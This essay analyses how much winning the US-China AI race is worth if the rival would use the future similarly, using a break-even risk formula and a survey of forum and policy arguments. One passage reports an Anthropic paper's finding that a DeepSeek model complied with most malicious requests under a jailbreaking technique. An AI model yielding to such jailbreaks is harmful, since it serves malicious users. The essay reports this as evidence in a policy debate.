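# How much an AI race is worth winning if rivals would use the future in similar ways

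## The value of winning as a difference between two futures

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. American firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. In late September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 2 October President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). As Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

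Much of the Western debate assumes that American labs should win. *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as accepted wisdom, even among people who expect the race to end badly for everyone. The reasoning is roughly that sufficiently advanced AI might give its owners a permanent lead. Early decisions about values or rulers might then become impossible to change, which is known as lock-in. Winning the race, in this sense, means gaining enough of a lead in advanced AI to decide how most of the long-run future goes, and that future is very large.

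The value of winning an AI race is the difference between the future one's own side would create and the future its rival would create. If one's own side loses and no disaster follows, the people and AI systems on the other side will still build something with the resources available, and that has a value too. The gain from winning may therefore be a good deal less than the whole value of the winner's future. A common mistake is to compare victory with nothing. For example, one commenter on the LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* suggested that winning could be at least as good as extinction would be bad, because victory means "using the whole resources of the lightcone for your values". (The lightcone is, roughly, the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.)

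Some formal work compares winning with getting nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a contest with a substantial prize for the winner alone and little for anyone who comes later, and concludes that the only rational strategy is to race, even in the face of existential risk. Military planners may well see the race this way, but this is an assumption, and it matters because the prize is a large part of what makes competitors hurry. In Gan's model of three competing labs, the contest for a commercial prize explains 65 percent of the catastrophe risk that racing adds if full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) questions the value of the prize, asking "are foreign values really worse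 than local ones?"

### Who is doing the valuing

How much winning is worth depends partly on who is judging. The argument here concerns an impartial valuer, who judges futures by how good they are overall and gives no extra weight to their own country, company or species. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contrasts two outlooks. The impartial one is to seek the best outcome for the whole world over the long future. The other, which Karnofsky thinks is more common, is to try to make sure that one's home country leads in AI research.

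Many impartial valuers who think about the very long run also hold, at least as a working assumption, that value is linear, meaning that putting twice the resources to the same good use is twice as good, without limit. On this view, the millionth galaxy full of flourishing people adds as much value as the first.

Most people find this counterintuitive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people and observes that few of us would swap a guarantee of it for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. One response is that value has a ceiling. But the paper notes that if the universe already contains a great many beings elsewhere, anything humanity does is a small change to a large total, and a curve with a ceiling is almost straight over small changes.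 So a person who believes in the ceiling may act much like a linear valuer, though with more concern for losses than for gains.

Linearity matters because it rules out an attractive argument for worrying less about who wins. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Drexler (2018) argued that a thousandfold growth in resources would remove most of the reason for greed. Drexler assumed that a party's benefit grows with the logarithm of its resources, so each doubling is worth the same as the one before.

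Suppose two parties hold half a unit each, and the total then grows by half. A party that takes 90 percent of the new total more than doubles its gain compared with an even split and leaves the other worse off than at the start, so conflict is likely. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each party a gain of about 6.9 on a natural-log scale, and taking 90 percent raises that only to about 7.5. Even the party with the remaining tenth has 200 times what it began with. Trying to take the larger share is then a poor bet because it might start a fight. At these numbers, an even split is better if the attempt has more than about an 8 percent chance of forfeiting all the growth.

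For someone who values resources linearly, the same division is a choice between 500 units and 900. The larger share is worth 80 percent more, so grabbing it is worthwhile as long as the chance of forfeiting the growth is below about 44 percent.

Drexler's later article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes that the logarithm is an imperfect model of what people want. A strict logarithm values a rise from $100 million to $200 million a year as much as a rise from $100,000 to $200,000, but most people would want the second far more. If anything, this strengthens Drexler's case for ordinary wants, which can be largely satisfied, but it doesn't help with wants that can't be. The same person can have both kinds. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the idea that the benefit from spending on oneself diminishes quickly with wealth, while the benefit from spending on moral goods stays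 roughly linear. If so, a person could find Drexler's bargain good enough for selfish purposes and still want the other 400 units for moral ones.

A linear valuer therefore needs another reason to see the stakes as small. One possible reason is that the rival would use the resources in much the same way, so it matters less who holds them, however many there are.

### The formula

Let own-side value, V_O, be the expected value of the future if one's own side wins and no disaster occurs, and let rival value, V_R, be the same thing for a rival's victory. Value after disaster, V_F, is the expected value of the future if AI development ends in extinction or loss of human control. Write p for the chance that one's own side wins, given no disaster, and r for the chance of disaster. The expected value of the future is then

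(1 − r) × (p·V_O + (1 − p)·V_R) + r·V_F

Karnofsky's essay sorts strategies for AI into a "competition" frame, concerned with who develops advanced AI first, and a "caution" frame, concerned with how they develop it. In the formula, competition aims to raise p and caution aims to lower r, but hurrying tends to raise both.

Two simplifications make the role of the rival's future easier to see. Set V_O at 1 and V_F at 0, and let the rival ratio, b, stand for V_R divided by V_O, so that b = 0.9 means the rival's future is nine tenths as good as one's own side's. The formula shrinks to

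(1 − r) × (b + p(1 − b))

If b lies between 0 and 1, a future that avoids disaster is worth at least b whoever wins, and a win for one's own side adds only the remaining 1 − b. The drop in the value of winning from 1 to 1 − b is the overlap discount.

Other papers use the same quantity under different names. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assigns a state a payoff of 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a safe loss, so its "winner's advantage" W equals 1 − b. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) weights a rival's win by 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between competitors in an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

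### How much risk winning can justify

Racing raises the chance of winning, but if haste makes accidents more likely, it also raises the risk of disaster. The break-even risk is the added chance of disaster at which racing stops being better than not racing.

To find it, let racing lift the chance of winning from p₀ to p₁ and the chance of disaster from r to r + x. Racing and not racing are equally good when

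(1 − r − x) × (b + p₁(1 − b)) = (1 − r) × (b + p₀(1 − b))

and solving for x gives

x = (1 − r)(p₁ − p₀)(1 − b) / (b + p₁(1 − b))

The numerator is what racing gains if it adds no risk. It equals the chance of surviving, times the improvement in the odds of winning, times the difference in value between the two futures. The denominator is the value of the future if one's own side races and the world survives, which each extra point of risk endangers.

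This example assumes that the baseline disaster risk is 10 percent and that racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. These are round numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| Rival ratio (b) | Expected value without racing | Expected value with racing, if it adds no risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 34 points |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.81 | 15 points |
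| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.882 | 2.8 points |
| 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.3 points |

Someone who sees no value in the rival's future should be willing to accept a rise in the total chance of disaster from 10 percent to nearly 44 percent for those better odds. Someone who thinks the rival's future is half as good as their own should stop at 25 percent, and someone who thinks it is nine tenths as good should stop just short of 13 percent. All three can agree about the technology and how the race is going, and differ only over b, the relative value of the rival's future.

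The break-even risk also falls faster than the value of winning. As b rises from 0 to 0.9, the value of winning falls by a factor of ten and the break-even risk by a factor of about twelve. A good rival future weakens the case for racing in two ways. It makes victory less of an improvement, and it makes disaster a greater loss, because disaster destroys the rival's future along with one's own.

*Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects by splitting the value of any action into an "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and a "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. In the row with b = 0.9, the future without racing is worth 0.95 if it survives, so the existential impact of 2.8 percentage points of extra risk is a loss of about 0.026. Racing improves the surviving future by 0.03, and the chance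 of survival with the extra risk is about 87 percent, so the trajectory impact is a gain of about 0.026, which offsets the loss, as it should at break-even.

The formula simplifies by giving both winners the same chance of disaster. If a rival's project would run a 20 percent risk and one's own only 10 percent, then a win by one's own side is worth 0.9 and a win by the rival 0.8, even if both would use the future in exactly the same way. A rival's carelessness is therefore a reason to want to win that doesn't depend on a difference in values, and the overlap discount does not reduce it. But this reason holds only if one's own side stays careful while racing, which is itself in question.

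### What the discount leaves untouched

Winning can still be worth a vast amount after the discount for a rival's similar use of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of star systems within reach at roughly 10²². A linear valuer who thinks a rival would use them nine tenths as well would still lose the equivalent of 10²¹ star systems if the rival won. In the worked example with b = 0.9, racing without added risk raises the expected value of the future by about 3 percent. That is some thirty times the threshold in the paper, which suggests that altruists should treat as a "grand challenge" anything whose surrounding decisions shift that value by one part in a thousand. So even with the discount, the race can still be important, and a better chance of winning can still be worth a great deal of money. The discount matters only when winning requires a sacrifice on the same scale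 as the prize, such as an added risk of disaster.

Grace attributes this reply to an imagined friend, who grants that racing will very likely lead to death and that survivors would probably squander most of the value. The friend still wants to race because so much depends on which side does "the squandering". The friend is right about how much is at stake, but overlooks that a disaster would remove all the value, including what the rival would have achieved, while a loss to the rival would remove only the difference between the two sides' futures.

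A modest difference in value between two futures can sometimes outweigh a risk of disaster. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction but make all later civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If value is linear, this is a bad deal, because expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Someone who expects a 5 percent gap between an American and a Chinese future could reason in the same way and accept a small added risk to avoid the worse one. The amount of risk worth accepting depends on how much racing changes the odds of getting the better future.

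The rival ratio b also depends on which outcome is given a value of zero. The calculations so far give disaster that value, which is the natural choice because the trade is between the chance of winning and the risk of disaster. Suppose someone instead puts zero at the least acceptable human future, which was worth 0.8 on the old scale. Own-side value becomes 0.2, rival value becomes 0.1, and b drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The break-even risk is still 2.8 points, because disaster is now worth −0.8 in the full formula, so winning is no more important than before. People who disagree about whether a rival's future would be "half as good" may only be using different zero points. The same caution applies if disaster itself has some value, which *The standard case for delaying AI* argues is possible because AI systems that displaced humanity might build a valuable civilisation.

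The value of b can also be negative, because a rival's future could be worse than extinction. Winning is then worth more than the whole of V_O. With b = −0.5, the break-even risk in the example rises to 58 points. With b = −1, a future without racing is worth nothing on average, because the equally likely good and bad outcomes cancel out. Racing would then be no worse than not racing, even if it made disaster certain. Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that a struggle among technologically mature powers could end worse than a takeover by misaligned AI, if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is no plausible limit to how bad a future can be, since a hell ten times the size seems roughly ten times as bad.

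A small chance of a terrible outcome under a rival can therefore greatly raise the value of winning. If a rival's victory has a 95 percent chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 5 percent chance of one worth −10, its average value is about 0.36, and the break-even risk rises from 2.8 points to 20. Anyone who argues for a high b has to argue both that the rival's typical outcomes are decent and that its worst outcomes are rare. V_O must likewise include the worst outcomes of one's own side.

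Finally, the discount does not apply to people who care specially about their own nation, family or survival. Roussel and colleagues model states that want survival, prosperity and position in the international system. For such a state the winner's advantage may be close to 1, while an impartial valuer puts b at 0.9 for the same two futures because they value different things. The LessWrong commenter who valued victory at the whole lightcone also remarked that, for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. Someone with that motive has little use for b but every reason to care about r.

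Many people who want America to win instead hold that an American victory would be better for the world, which is a claim about V_O and V_R that an impartial valuer can examine. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post about a future led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), a non-American who supports the American side wonders whether that preference is "just selfish" and a product of personal circumstances. In April 2025, Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* whether anyone had written down a justification for assuming that the American government's AGI would be better.

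## The case that American and Chinese futures would be much alike

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, by Tomás B., assumes, generously, that AGI will serve the national interest of whichever great power builds it (USG stands for the US government). Tomás B. asked what it would then mean for an AGI to serve "Democracy", "Confucianism" or "the American Constitution", and what life would be like for a foreigner under each in a "weird transhuman future", and didn't find it obvious which side to cheer for. Later in the discussion, Tomás B. granted that the CCP has committed "far larger crimes against its people in living memory", but added that it is now a very different organisation from what it was at its worst.

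A commenter on *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* reports that people who want America to win mostly fear a much less valuable far future under China, not a higher chance of an AI takeover. Sceptics reply that the two futures would be similar. This could mean that a typical person would live about as well in either, or that the two futures would be worth about the same in total. Most of the sceptics' arguments are about the typical person, but b depends on the total.

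### Repression without the fear of revolt

Governments repress people partly because they are afraid of losing power, and a government with superintelligent AI might have nothing to fear. The CCP's repression of its own people, a common reason to dread a Chinese victory, might therefore ease if China won the race.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written during Joe Biden's presidency. He argues that China's leader, Xi Jinping, put Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in camps because he feared they would revolt. Nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a technological singularity, a burst of AI-driven progress that packs millennia of advances into a few years, so there would be no reason for camps. There would also be so much wealth that nobody would care much how it was divided. Any ruler who wasn't a sadist could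 let people enjoy the results, and Alexander thinks that Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all clear "this low bar". He concludes that it isn't worth giving up any of humanity's chance of survival to get a better ruler among them, which, taken literally, puts b at almost 1.

Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, starts instead from the premise that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets it first.

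In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney, who prefers an American lead, accepts a weaker version of the argument. If tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who attempted serious violence, the state would have less need to police speech and thought, and might forbid little except violent rebellion. Delaney tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than China has today, and fairly high average welfare. But Delaney admits that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, even when firmly entrenched, and that freedom to say things that can't change anything may not add much to a life.

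A defender could correctly answer that no regime in history has been as secure as this one would be, but fear of revolt isn't the only reason to control people. Xi (2022), in *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity*, sets out a programme for reducing inequality that has a "non-material" side: more education in patriotism, collectivism and socialism, and better guidance of public discussion. Jackson Wagner, a commenter on Tomás B.'s post, mentions Xi's bans on "decadent" entertainment such as video games and boy bands. Such entertainment poses little threat to the Party, so this sort of control could easily outlast the fear of revolt.

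A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests that the CCP could use AI to enforce loyalty and automate ideological conformity, perhaps better than human officials can. So AI might make repression unnecessary but also nearly effortless. The argument that repression would ease is therefore more convincing about camps than about censorship.

### Persecution in a very large total

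Delaney argues that even if persecution doesn't ease, it would count for little in the value of the whole future. Most people in a CCP-led future would probably be culturally Han Chinese, either because the state had assimilated its minorities, perhaps brutally, or because minorities had played little part in settling space. Someone who cares about lives in proportion to their number would see this century's persecutions as deeply tragic, but as a tiny part of a total that includes trillions of later lives. If a hundred million people suffered terribly and ten trillion people lived afterwards, there would be one victim for every 100,000 later people.

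The arithmetic is fine, although it is uncomfortable to discount the minorities because few of them will be left. The bigger problem is that persecution is also evidence of how a government might use more power. A government that has locked up an ethnic group using ordinary powers might do worse with extraordinary ones, to digital minds or to anyone else it had no use for, and those victims could number in the trillions too. JenniferRM, another commenter on Tomás B.'s post, imagines an AI that cared only about Han Chinese people and killed everyone else. That seems very unlikely, but even a small chance of something so bad would lower b.

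The usual reply to criticism of China's record is that America's is bad too. One commenter on Arjun Panickssery's post *China Derangement Syndrome* proposed judging countries by how many people they imprison and how many they kill in foreign wars. China does better on both, with an incarceration rate about a fifth of America's. The commenter later conceded that incarceration was a weaker signal than it had seemed, since it misses things like censorship and limits on where people may live. Another commenter pointed out that China has fought four wars on or near its borders since 1949 and has had little ability to fight further away. It may have avoided distant wars only because it was too weak to fight them.

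### A winner that keeps to itself

Panickssery's argument matters most to people who live in neither country. Panickssery sees no basis for many Americans' fear that a China with advanced AI would take over Western governments. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700, and China spends 1.7 percent of GDP on its military, compared with 3.4 percent for the United States. Panickssery also quotes Henry Kissinger's view that American exceptionalism is "missionary", whereas China "does not proselytize". On this account, American leaders have often tried to make foreigners live as Americans do, while Chinese leaders have little wish to spread their own way of life.

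Panickssery's claim that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border is too strong. Commenters cite a Chinese fleet's invasion of Sri Lanka in the fifteenth century and the Mongol dynasty's expeditions against Japan and Java. Panickssery also concedes in an addendum that a European in 1895 could have made a similar case for ignoring the United States, which had a tiny army and had barely left its own continent.

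If China did keep to itself, though, it would not have won in the full sense, because other countries would still decide what happened in much of the future. This would raise b even if Chinese and American values had nothing in common. How much an American should worry about losing the lightcone therefore depends partly on whether China would try to take all of it.

### What ordinary people want

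People in China and the United States mostly want the same things: health, comfort, time with family and friends, and some control over their own lives. A state that tried to please its population, whether from kindness or habit, would provide much the same things in either country.

Some survey evidence supports this view. One reply to Tomás B. cites Christian Welzel's 2011 study *The Asian Values Thesis Revisited*, which used data from 87 countries to test whether Asian cultures resist values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and freedom of expression. Japan scored higher on these values than the United States or Britain. The gap between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant once Welzel controlled for development, including education and access to information. If development is the cause, a China made rich by AI should come to hold these values more strongly.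 Another commenter, robo, says that people vary more within countries than between them.

There are some differences. A researcher who commented on Delaney's post reported that 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Large majorities in both countries did not, but the minority who did would matter if they ended up in charge.

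The argument is weak here because the public may not decide. The commenter robo expects that a hundred random Americans writing a constitution for an AI would care more about political self-determination, and less about unity, than a hundred random Chinese people. Another commenter replied that the real writers wouldn't be random, and that a hundred Google employees would not answer like a hundred ordinary Americans. Delaney adds that Taiwan shares China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal and pluralistic, so the problem is less "Chinese values" than how the CCP governs. The similarity of ordinary people should therefore reassure someone who fears Chinese culture much more than someone who fears the CCP.

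### Change over centuries

The CCP's outlook has changed enormously within one lifetime. Xi's speech says that in the reform period that began in 1978, the Party came to see that "poverty is not socialism" and allowed some people and regions to get rich first. Wagner goes further, saying that China switched to a much more capitalist system after Mao and now only pays lip service to many of the old policies. If the doctrine can change that much in fifty years, it seems odd to use the current version to predict the next million years.

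If Carthage had beaten Rome in the Punic Wars more than two thousand years ago, a person walking around Europe today might not notice the difference. Similarly, Jupiter-sized computers built by the distant heirs of the People's Republic of China may not be so different from those built by the heirs of the United States.

The person in Europe would probably notice a difference, since French, Spanish and Italian all descend from Latin. But it is much harder to say whether a Carthaginian Europe would be a better or worse place to live, which is what matters to someone judging impartially.

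Mitchell_Porter, replying to JenniferRM, suggests that the break with the past may be even sharper because, next to a superintelligence, the differences among human political systems shrink to "trivial reorderings of power relations" among nearly powerless beings. Neither the Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers addresses agents with godlike power. Another commenter expects the outcome to be "randomly sampled from approximately the same distribution" no matter who starts the process.

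This last claim is only that nobody can tell in advance which future would be better, so the two could still look nothing alike. The effect on b is the same, because V_O and V_R are expected values. Two lottery tickets with the same odds are worth the same before the draw, even if one of them later wins.

All of this depends on values being free to change. Rome could not make its institutions permanent, but an AI that enforced its founders' instructions indefinitely might. Suppose that b is 0.6 if early values lock in and 1 if they drift, and that the American future is worth the same either way. The expected value of b is then 0.8 if the chance of lock-in is 50 percent, and 0.96 if it is 10 percent. Anyone who relies on drift has to explain why AI would not stop it, and people who want to race because they think the winner's lead will be permanent can't consistently make that argument.

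Wagner thinks American voters will get a couple of chances to change direction before any outcome becomes permanent, and that Chinese citizens might not. If so, the American side would benefit from change during the few years when it was still possible.

### Who would share the wealth

Some people think that an ordinary person would do better under China. In the discussion of Tomás B.'s question, the commenter sammyboiz argues that for fifty years the gains from American productivity have gone to the very rich while working-class wages have stagnated. Sammyboiz expects AGI to continue the trend, leaving most Americans to survive on a basic income at best. The commenter believes the Chinese government has capitalism under control and would be likelier to share, and considers fair distribution at least a hundred times as important as free speech. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua makes a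 similar promise in *Smart tech, better lives* (2026), which describes a "people-centered philosophy" that puts human well-being ahead of returns to capital.

Wagner replied that Xi seems to believe in equality and dignity for ordinary people, but strongly opposes "welfarism". Xi's August 2021 speech supports both points. In it, he set a goal of bringing income gaps within an "appropriate range" by the middle of the century, using taxes, social insurance and transfers. He also warned that China must avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", even once it has become much richer.

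Wagner suggests that Xi's attitude might soften if AGI produced vast wealth, since his present reluctance may be about cost. The speech counts against this, because in it Xi extends the warning to a richer China. But the worry he states is idleness, which does little economic harm if machines do nearly all the work. A leader who thinks hardship is good for people could still object to it.

Chinese policy has become somewhat more generous since the speech. Caixin's *Year in Review* (2025) describes a "welfare turn", and The Star's *China pivots to ‘investing in people’ strategy as growth engine switches gears* (2026) reports plans to spend more on social safety nets. But according to Trivium China (2025), officials call the extra spending "catch-up" rather than welfarism, and insist that it stay within the state's means.

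China's response to AI has mostly been about work. *China targets wage reform to shield labour market from AI disruptions* (Li, 2026) describes a five-year plan built on vocational training, collective wage bargaining and a larger middle-income group. None of that helps much if there are no jobs to train for or bargain over. Cai Fang, a leading Chinese labour economist, has proposed something closer to what sammyboiz has in mind. According to *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026), Cai wants pensions for all older people regardless of contributions, and income support that borrows from universal basic income. The idea is not yet policy, but it is at least respectable, since Cai's article appeared on the front page of a newspaper published by the Central Party School, which trains senior officials.

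*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* sensibly proposes testing countries by how they share the abundance they already have. The United States does badly on this test, and the post predicts that AI will help lock in an American oligarchy. It still argues that "a less bad hell is less bad", and so calls this outcome slightly preferable to a Chinese oligarchy.

China doesn't do well on the same test. Its public pension scheme for farmers and informal workers pays an average basic pension of 260 yuan ($39) a month, according to *Guo Shuqing’s Proposal to Reform China’s Social Security* (Jia and Zhu, 2026). *China's Social Security System Fails to Narrow Inequality, Chinese Scholars Argue*, also by Jia and Zhu, covers a paper in a Central Party School journal that calls for higher pensions for farmers and lower ones for civil servants. China is poorer than the United States,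 which partly excuses the low payments but not the gap between farmers and officials.

Wagner also doubts that America would stay as it is. If AI wrecked ordinary people's incomes, voters might quickly push the country towards a generous basic income, even if it still called itself capitalist. That assumes voters would still have power, just as sammyboiz's hopes assume the Party would still care about people whose labour it no longer needed. There is little reason to call either country clearly fairer.

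### Good lives and total value

For a linear valuer, the dispute over sharing has low stakes. Giving a star system to each of the eight billion people now alive would use less than a trillionth of the 10²² or so within reach. Whether a government does something like this would matter immensely to those people but barely change the total value, which depends on how the other star systems are used.

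The typical person's welfare matters to the total when there are trillions of people, but the number of people matters just as much. If lives in a Chinese future were 95 percent as good as in an American one, and there were half as many of them, b would be below 0.5. Alexander's argument that any non-sadist would let people enjoy themselves is about the quality of lives and doesn't settle how many there would be.

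The last argument does address the total value of the future. Many people who think about the long-run future believe that using it well would take a long period of careful moral reflection before anyone settled most of the universe. Hardly any government seems suited to that, including those of the United States and China. If both countries would miss most of the available value, their futures might differ little in value.

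This doesn't follow, because b is a ratio. If an American future achieved 2 percent of what was possible and a Chinese future 1 percent, both would be dismal failures, but b would be only 0.5. The ratio can also be well below 1 when the typical outcomes are identical. If both countries would usually produce a future worth 1 percent of the best, but America had a 2 percent chance of reaching the best and China a 1 percent chance, V_O would be about 0.03 and V_R about 0.02, on a scale where the best future is worth 1. That would make b about two thirds.

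Delaney expects people in a CCP-led future to live fairly well on average, perhaps better than pessimists suppose. Delaney still wants America to lead, because a "pretty good" future could fall astronomically short of an excellent one.

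## The case that the difference would be large

Delaney's reason for preferring an American lead is about the very long run. The best-known public arguments for an American lead are mostly about the next few years, and readers can easily mistake a strong case about present security for a case about the long-run future.

### Present security and the long run

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological lead of twenty or thirty years was in the Gulf War. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks superintelligence could even let the leading country disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. He also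 argues that a country two years ahead could pause for six months to make its systems safe and still keep its lead, while a country two months ahead could not. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because robot soldiers and police would never mutiny.

In terms of the formula, the military claim explains why there might be a winner at all. The safety claim concerns r, the chance of disaster, and would hold even if both governments wanted exactly the same future. Only the claim about permanent dictatorship bears on b. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. That argument is also about r, so someone could accept it and still think a Chinese future would be far worse.

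Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, concentrates even more on the near term. It calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, mainly through tighter controls on chips and on Chinese labs' use of American models. It warns that the CCP would use better AI for repression, hacking and war, and that a close race would push labs in both countries to cut corners. It also reports that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is a reason to worry about carelessness at Chinese labs, but it is little evidence of how the Chinese government would use the far future.

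The paper objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Its most relevant point for the long run is that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI may remove that need. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence. The company also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

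In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks how humanity can survive its "technological adolescence". One danger he sees is a "global totalitarian dictatorship", so his concern clearly extends to the long run. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that his alarm about China is strange, because he concedes that "the Chinese people themselves" are most likely to suffer from the CCP's AI-enabled repression.

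An impartial valuer can't dismiss the harm on those grounds, because a person under surveillance in Chengdu counts as much as one in Chicago. But if America won and left China alone, the repression would happen in both futures, so it wouldn't contribute to the difference between them. It adds to the value of winning only if an American victory would end it or a Chinese victory would spread it.

Amodei doesn't seem to want to leave China alone. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he rules out using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own citizens, but accepts these uses against autocracies, which he wants intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" from within. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 he called for a coalition of democracies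 that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them.

Even a large American lead might not spread American values. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, gives the example of the internet, which American engineers designed to be open and decentralised. China turned it into a system of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. Chinese regulations already require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", while the United States has no comparable plan for democratic AI. Drexel also doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate. If neither does, it matters less how a future shaped entirely by one country would differ from a future shaped entirely by the other.

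### Room to correct mistakes

Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so prefers a system that can experiment and correct its errors. A government that locked in today's official doctrine would lock in its mistakes too. To an impartial valuer, Aschenbrenner's argument is better than praise for American values, because it doesn't require America to be right about anything yet.

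Elections are the most obvious means of correction. In the discussion of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Wagner says voters would have a couple of chances to change course. Part of the point is that people could react to what AI was doing to their lives while there was still time. Another commenter adds that courts, nonprofits and a free press could restrain an American government that tried to misuse early AGI. The same commenter thinks the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and near misses in China, citing the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Someone else replies that leading AI labs publish little wherever they are.

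An example shows how much correction could be worth. Suppose each country starts with a 30 percent chance of being on a good course, worth 1, and is otherwise on a bad one, worth 0. Each American election before lock-in has a one in four chance of repairing a bad course, and China has no way to repair one. After two elections, America's chance of a good outcome is about 61 percent and China's is still 30 percent. So b is about a half, even though both countries started with the same chance of being on a good course.

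The example leaves out that voters can also replace a good policy with a bad one. The argument holds only if they fix more mistakes than they make and have enough time to do so. JenniferRM, who defends America's record in the same discussion, observes that slaves built the White House and that a descendant of slaves eventually lived there as First Lady. This is a case of a country moving closer to its ideals, but it took about two centuries.

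Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, so one presidential term could bring more than forty years' worth. If lock-in came during that term, voters might have no chance to respond. An American victory could also end in rule by a few people, who would not need to hold another election.

### What a comfortable dictatorship would miss

Delaney's argument allows for a fairly pleasant Chinese future. Central planning has usually produced less innovation than markets, but superintelligent planners might handle information well enough to compete, and would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward.

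People in China today are not exceptionally unhappy either. On the World Happiness Report's measure of how people rate their lives, China scores 5.9, compared with 6.7 for Taiwan, 6.0 for South Korea and 5.6 for Indonesia. (China came top in a 2023 Ipsos poll, but that was an online survey and probably missed many of the rural poor.)

Delaney expects a CCP-led future to lack moral discovery. The best futures may depend on ideas that almost nobody holds now, just as few people in 1700 thought that women should vote. Over the past few centuries, moral concern has expanded to include peasants, women and ethnic minorities, and to some extent animals and future generations. Delaney's impression is that most of this expansion began in the West and spread from there, although Soviet gender norms were arguably ahead of Western ones for a while.

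A pluralistic society lets people argue for unusual ideas long enough to find out whether they are any good. If there is a moral truth, it is unlikely to be Xi Jinping Thought or any other current ideology. Even if there isn't, most people might prefer the results of open debate to those of restricted debate.

The treatment of animals and digital minds could matter most of all. Digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, could eventually far outnumber biological humans. Suppose they make up 99 percent of everyone who ever lives, and a good life is worth the same to each kind of being. A government that gave every human a wonderful life, but gave digital minds lives with no value, would achieve only 1 percent of what it could have. If the digital minds suffered, the total value could easily be negative.

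Delaney thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern this far, because they already take more interest in animals. The evidence for this is fairly weak. America's factory farms are awful, and people may only start to care about animals once their country has been rich for a while. One commenter suggested that China might even switch to meat substitutes sooner, since they are less of a political issue there.

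Charitable giving is weak evidence of how a country would use the future. China came last in a ranking of 24 countries, giving 0.03 percent of GDP compared with America's 1.44 percent, but Delaney puts little weight on this. Another commenter tried to persuade Chinese acquaintances to donate to a malaria charity and found that they usually thought the work was the local government's responsibility.

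The claim about moral philosophy is also open to challenge. Mohism, an ancient Chinese school, judged actions by their consequences and stressed human equality more than two thousand years before utilitarianism. When a reader asked for evidence that Western moral philosophy was stronger, Delaney admitted that the claim rested on an impression formed mostly from Western sources.

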